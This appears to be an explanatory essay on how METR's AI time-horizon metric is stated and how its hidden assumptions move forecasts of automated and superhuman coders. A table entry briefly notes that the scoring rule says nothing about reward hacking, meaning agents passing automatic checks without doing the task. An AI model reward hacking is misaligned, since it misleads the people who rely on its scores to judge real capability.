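A complete statement of a horizon includes the success rate, the reference group, the context those people had, the budgets for the people and the AI agents, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them, the scoring rule, and the kind of task. Headlines usually give only the success rate and a number of hours, with the rest on a methods page. The omitted details affect forecasts. For example, using a reference group that works ten times as fast can move a predicted date by a year or two.

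### One headline written out in full

In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa quotes a typical headline: Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A full version would read roughly like this:

> Claude Opus 4.5, working alone with up to 8 million tokens per attempt, should succeed in about half of its attempts at self-contained software and research tasks that take skilled professionals 4 hours 49 minutes. These professionals didn't know the code beforehand and had up to eight paid hours, and only their successful attempts count towards the time. A program checks whether the agent has succeeded.

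| Part of the statement | Value for Claude Opus 4.5 | Given in Kwa's note? |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | Yes, in the headline |
| Reference group | Skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Yes, further down |
| Context | Very little | Yes, in general terms |
| People's budget | Up to eight paid hours | No |
| Agent's budget | 8 million tokens, according to a later METR comparison | No |
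| Attempts and selection | Several per task, all of them counted | No |
| Scoring rule | Automatic, pass or fail | Partly: nothing on reward hacking |
| Kind of task | Mostly software and research | Yes |

A stated horizon should also include its confidence interval. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The most serious omission when stating a horizon is the agent's budget. Eli Lifland makes this point in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. Lifland co-wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years. He says that METR doesn't specifically define how many resources an agent gets, so his own forecasts count a success only if the agent is at least as efficient as a person.

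Jonas Moss explains in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that "80% success" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. Suppose an agent solves a three-hour task of average difficulty 80% of the time, an easier one 97% of the time and a harder one 35% of the time. If the three kinds are equally common, it solves a random three-hour task 71% of the time. Its 80% horizon is then three hours for tasks of average difficulty but shorter for random tasks, while its 50% horizon is the same for both.

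Moss thinks METR's figure is roughly the horizon for an average task. Nguyen and Fithian define it as the horizon for a random task. Their reading seems better because METR fits one curve to an agent's runs on all the tasks.

The 80% horizon also depends on how the agent does on much harder tasks. METR's curve has only two parameters, so better results on the longest tasks flatten it. Kwa notes that this can lower the 80% horizon, so an agent can appear less reliable after improving.

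The kind of task can matter more than anything else in the table. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 agents will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. With the slope of 0.84 used earlier, a 50% horizon of two working years would come with a 90% horizon of about seven weeks, so the prediction implies a much flatter success curve than METR usually finds.

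A horizon means little for some kinds of work, because it is useful only if agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and still doesn't know why it didn't predict success. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar problems with video understanding and with a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

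### Converting a factor into months

Suppose engineers at an AI company would do every task in the suite $f$ times as fast as METR's baseliners. An agent's horizon is then $f$ times shorter in the engineers' time. If horizons double every $D$ months, the agent reaches any given threshold later by

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 f$$

| Difference in speed | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
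|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

The 33-fold row shows the gap Naam finds between horizons based on benchmarks and those on OpenAI's own tasks. He thinks the original AI 2027 scenario overstates real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100, but points out that exponential growth would close even a gap that large in about seven doublings.

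The best agents had a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, measured in baseliners' time, so they need another 2.1 doublings to reach one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it in April 2027. If the month is measured in the time of people who are ten times as fast, they would reach it in April 2028. At seven months per doubling, the dates would be November 2027 and October 2029.

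The formula should use the doubling time that holds as agents approach the threshold, which may differ from today's. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from 3.5 months to seven during 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). By its calculation, horizons after two years would be about ten times as long at the faster pace as at the slower one. Closing a tenfold gap would take two years at the slower pace instead of one. November's reported doubling time, 3.6 months, does not yet show a slowdown.

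### When the gap isn't constant

The formula works only if the same factor applies to every task. METR's small experiment with its own code might suggest that outsiders instead need a fixed 80 minutes to learn how a codebase works. A maintainer's 167-hour job would then take an outsider 168 hours and 20 minutes, which would delay reaching the threshold by about one day. A constant 12-fold difference fits the same experiment about as well, but would cause a delay of 13 months.

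If the speed advantage of the company's engineers over baseliners grows with task length, an agent's horizon doubles more slowly when measured in the engineers' time. Suppose the engineers are five times as fast as baseliners on one-hour tasks and 18 times as fast on 40-hour tasks. When an agent's horizon rises from one hour to 40 hours in baseliners' time, it rises from 12 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in the engineers' time. That is 3.5 doublings instead of 5.3, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 5.5 months, and the forecast delay grows with each later threshold.

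The gap can also widen over time because agents improve more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's published success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, doubling every five months. At that pace it would reach a working month in May 2029, about nine months later than at METR's pace. The same success rates imply an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, doubling about every 18 months, which would reach a working month in 2041. The choice of success rate alone therefore moves the date from 2029 to 2041, although the 2041 date isn't a serious forecast because unclear requests and broken tools probably hold the 80% horizon down.

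The bias could run the other way if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, as ErnestScribbler feared, though nobody has shown that it did. If the people who timed the 40-hour tasks were 2.3 times as fast as those who timed the one-hour tasks, a task rated at 40 hours would take an ordinary baseliner 92 hours. An agent horizon that rose from one hour to 40 hours on METR's scale would then have risen from one hour to 92, and the true doubling time would be about 2.9 months instead of 3.6.

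### Equal ratios aren't equal steps

Converting factors into months also assumes that each doubling is equally hard for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 study, described earlier, found otherwise. In the simpler of their two models, the probability $p$ that system $j$ completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is given by

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability, $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises, and the function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's method assumes $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let $f$ curve, with the same shape for every system, and checked how well the fitted model predicted success on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit.

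Their estimates were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 measures. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better at every task length than one with a four-minute horizon. A tenfold downward correction within that range therefore represents a much smaller loss of real progress than one from five hours to 30 minutes, though the formula converts both to the same number of months.

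Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the study casts little doubt on recent horizons, but it does weaken the case for extrapolating them. The tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay straight beyond that. Horizons would rise sharply with little real progress if the curve flattened again, or stall if it steepened.

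They also found that METR's published horizons match their estimates of ability, after rescaling, almost perfectly. The published horizons match their own estimates of the horizons visibly less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to which system is more capable, and by how much, than to the length of task each one can do.

### The superhuman coder in AI 2027

Forecasters have to choose a standard before they can name a date. The AI 2027 team chose a demanding one, the "superhuman coder". Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the leading AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would do the coding in AI research 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer. If work could be divided perfectly, a company with 100 research engineers would gain the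 output of 90,000 copies of its best one. The definition covers running experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a critique of the forecast, notes that METR's tasks compare agents with competent people, not the best person at a leading company, so the trend may overstate progress towards a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic do allow for this difference. They estimate that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of six months on real work, based on how long the best people take when given strong incentives, or ten years on harder versions of METR's tasks, timed by METR's method. The 20-fold allowance covers both the faster people and the messier work. At the 4.5 months per doubling that they assumed, it adds 19 months to the forecast.

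Lifland estimated the requirement at ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic estimated it at a month and a half. These estimates differ by a factor of 80, but both forecasters' models gave 2027 as the median date. One reason is that both thought growth might be *superexponential*, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The table compares each requirement with the best model's 80% horizon in March 2025, which was 15 minutes, and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

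| 80% horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

With constant doublings, the disagreement is worth 28 months. With shrinking ones, it is worth about eight. (The full model also adjusts for cost, for unreleased models and for AI speeding up research.) The shrinking doublings last 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.6 and so on, and their total can never exceed

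$$\frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, and any finite requirement has been met.

### Could a horizon become infinite?

In the AXRP interview, Lifland defends the idea that a horizon can be infinite. He defines a task's length as the time a suitable person would take, assuming that they always finish eventually, since with unlimited time they could try every possible strategy. On this view, people's horizons are infinite and only their budgets are limited. If AI systems one day outperform the best person at practically every task, they would succeed nearly every time at every task length, so their 50% horizon would also be infinite. An exponential stays finite at every date, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

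Lifland also has a more intuitive argument for why a fivefold increase in task length seems easier when tasks are already long. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate skills. Someone who can carry out a 100-year project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and would need to learn little more for a 500-year one.

But people are limited by ability as well as time. If they would finish fewer than half of the tasks of some length even with unlimited time, their horizon is finite. An AI system could then be better than everyone and still have a finite horizon. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when they recorded the interview, gives the example of a kind of task that only one person in 10,000 can do, and that takes that person an hour. METR's method would rate it as a one-hour task. An AI system that succeeded at such tasks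 30% of the time would have a 50% horizon of less than an hour, despite being thousands of times as likely to succeed as a random person. Lifland agrees that this is unintuitive, but says that in practice only a few of METR's baseliners failed at any one task. Filan also objects that if people and AI systems can each do tasks the other can't, the horizon depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

Data on very long tasks are scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to just 31. The later suite has longer tasks, but most of their lengths are estimates. Kwa adds that most projects lasting months involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone, and we can't tell which from METR's tasks.

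Lifland's argument is a good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, if AI systems do overtake people at everything, but it doesn't establish when. He expects success curves to flatten as agents get better at long tasks, and concedes that this may not be happening yet. He also finds it hard to estimate how fast doubling times will shrink, and relies partly on intuition. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite in three years if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, but in 30 years if each took 1% less. Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for an eventual infinite horizon, but warns that changing this rate of shrinkage alone can move the AI Futures Project's forecast from 2028 to 2050.

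Whether the horizon grows superexponentially may matter less than it seems. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 11 doublings above today's 40-hour horizon. If the horizon kept doubling at a constant rate, every 3.6 months, agents would reach that length around the end of 2029. No individual has ever done a longer task, so hours would then stop being a useful measure.

### The automated coder

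The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now uses a somewhat weaker standard. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an "automated coder" as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than the AI. This replaces the comparison of speeds with a choice that a company could face. But the definition doesn't specify what horizon the AI would need, so the forecasters have to guess it.

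Forecast dates depend on the horizon the forecaster thinks is necessary. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four months per doubling he was assuming, that brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so roughly a third of the change came from requiring a shorter horizon.

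By August the group preferred another method. Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagreed too much about superexponential growth. They gave most weight instead to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. Engineers with an uplift of 1 gain nothing from AI, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. This gives

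$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

or May 2028.

A forecast based on uplift depends less on the required final value. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The starting value is much less certain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and considered that too low. The formula gives September 2027 if uplift starts at 4 and May 2029 if it starts at 1.2.

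Each forecaster combined uplift with horizons and company revenue, then adjusted the result for what the model leaves out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
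| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months after these estimates, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a company would presumably not need human coders either, so Halstead's and Lifland's August medians look out of date.

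Whether AI caused the acceleration is uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 and use researchers' judgement, reported uplift and the share of research that AI does, rather than a task horizon.
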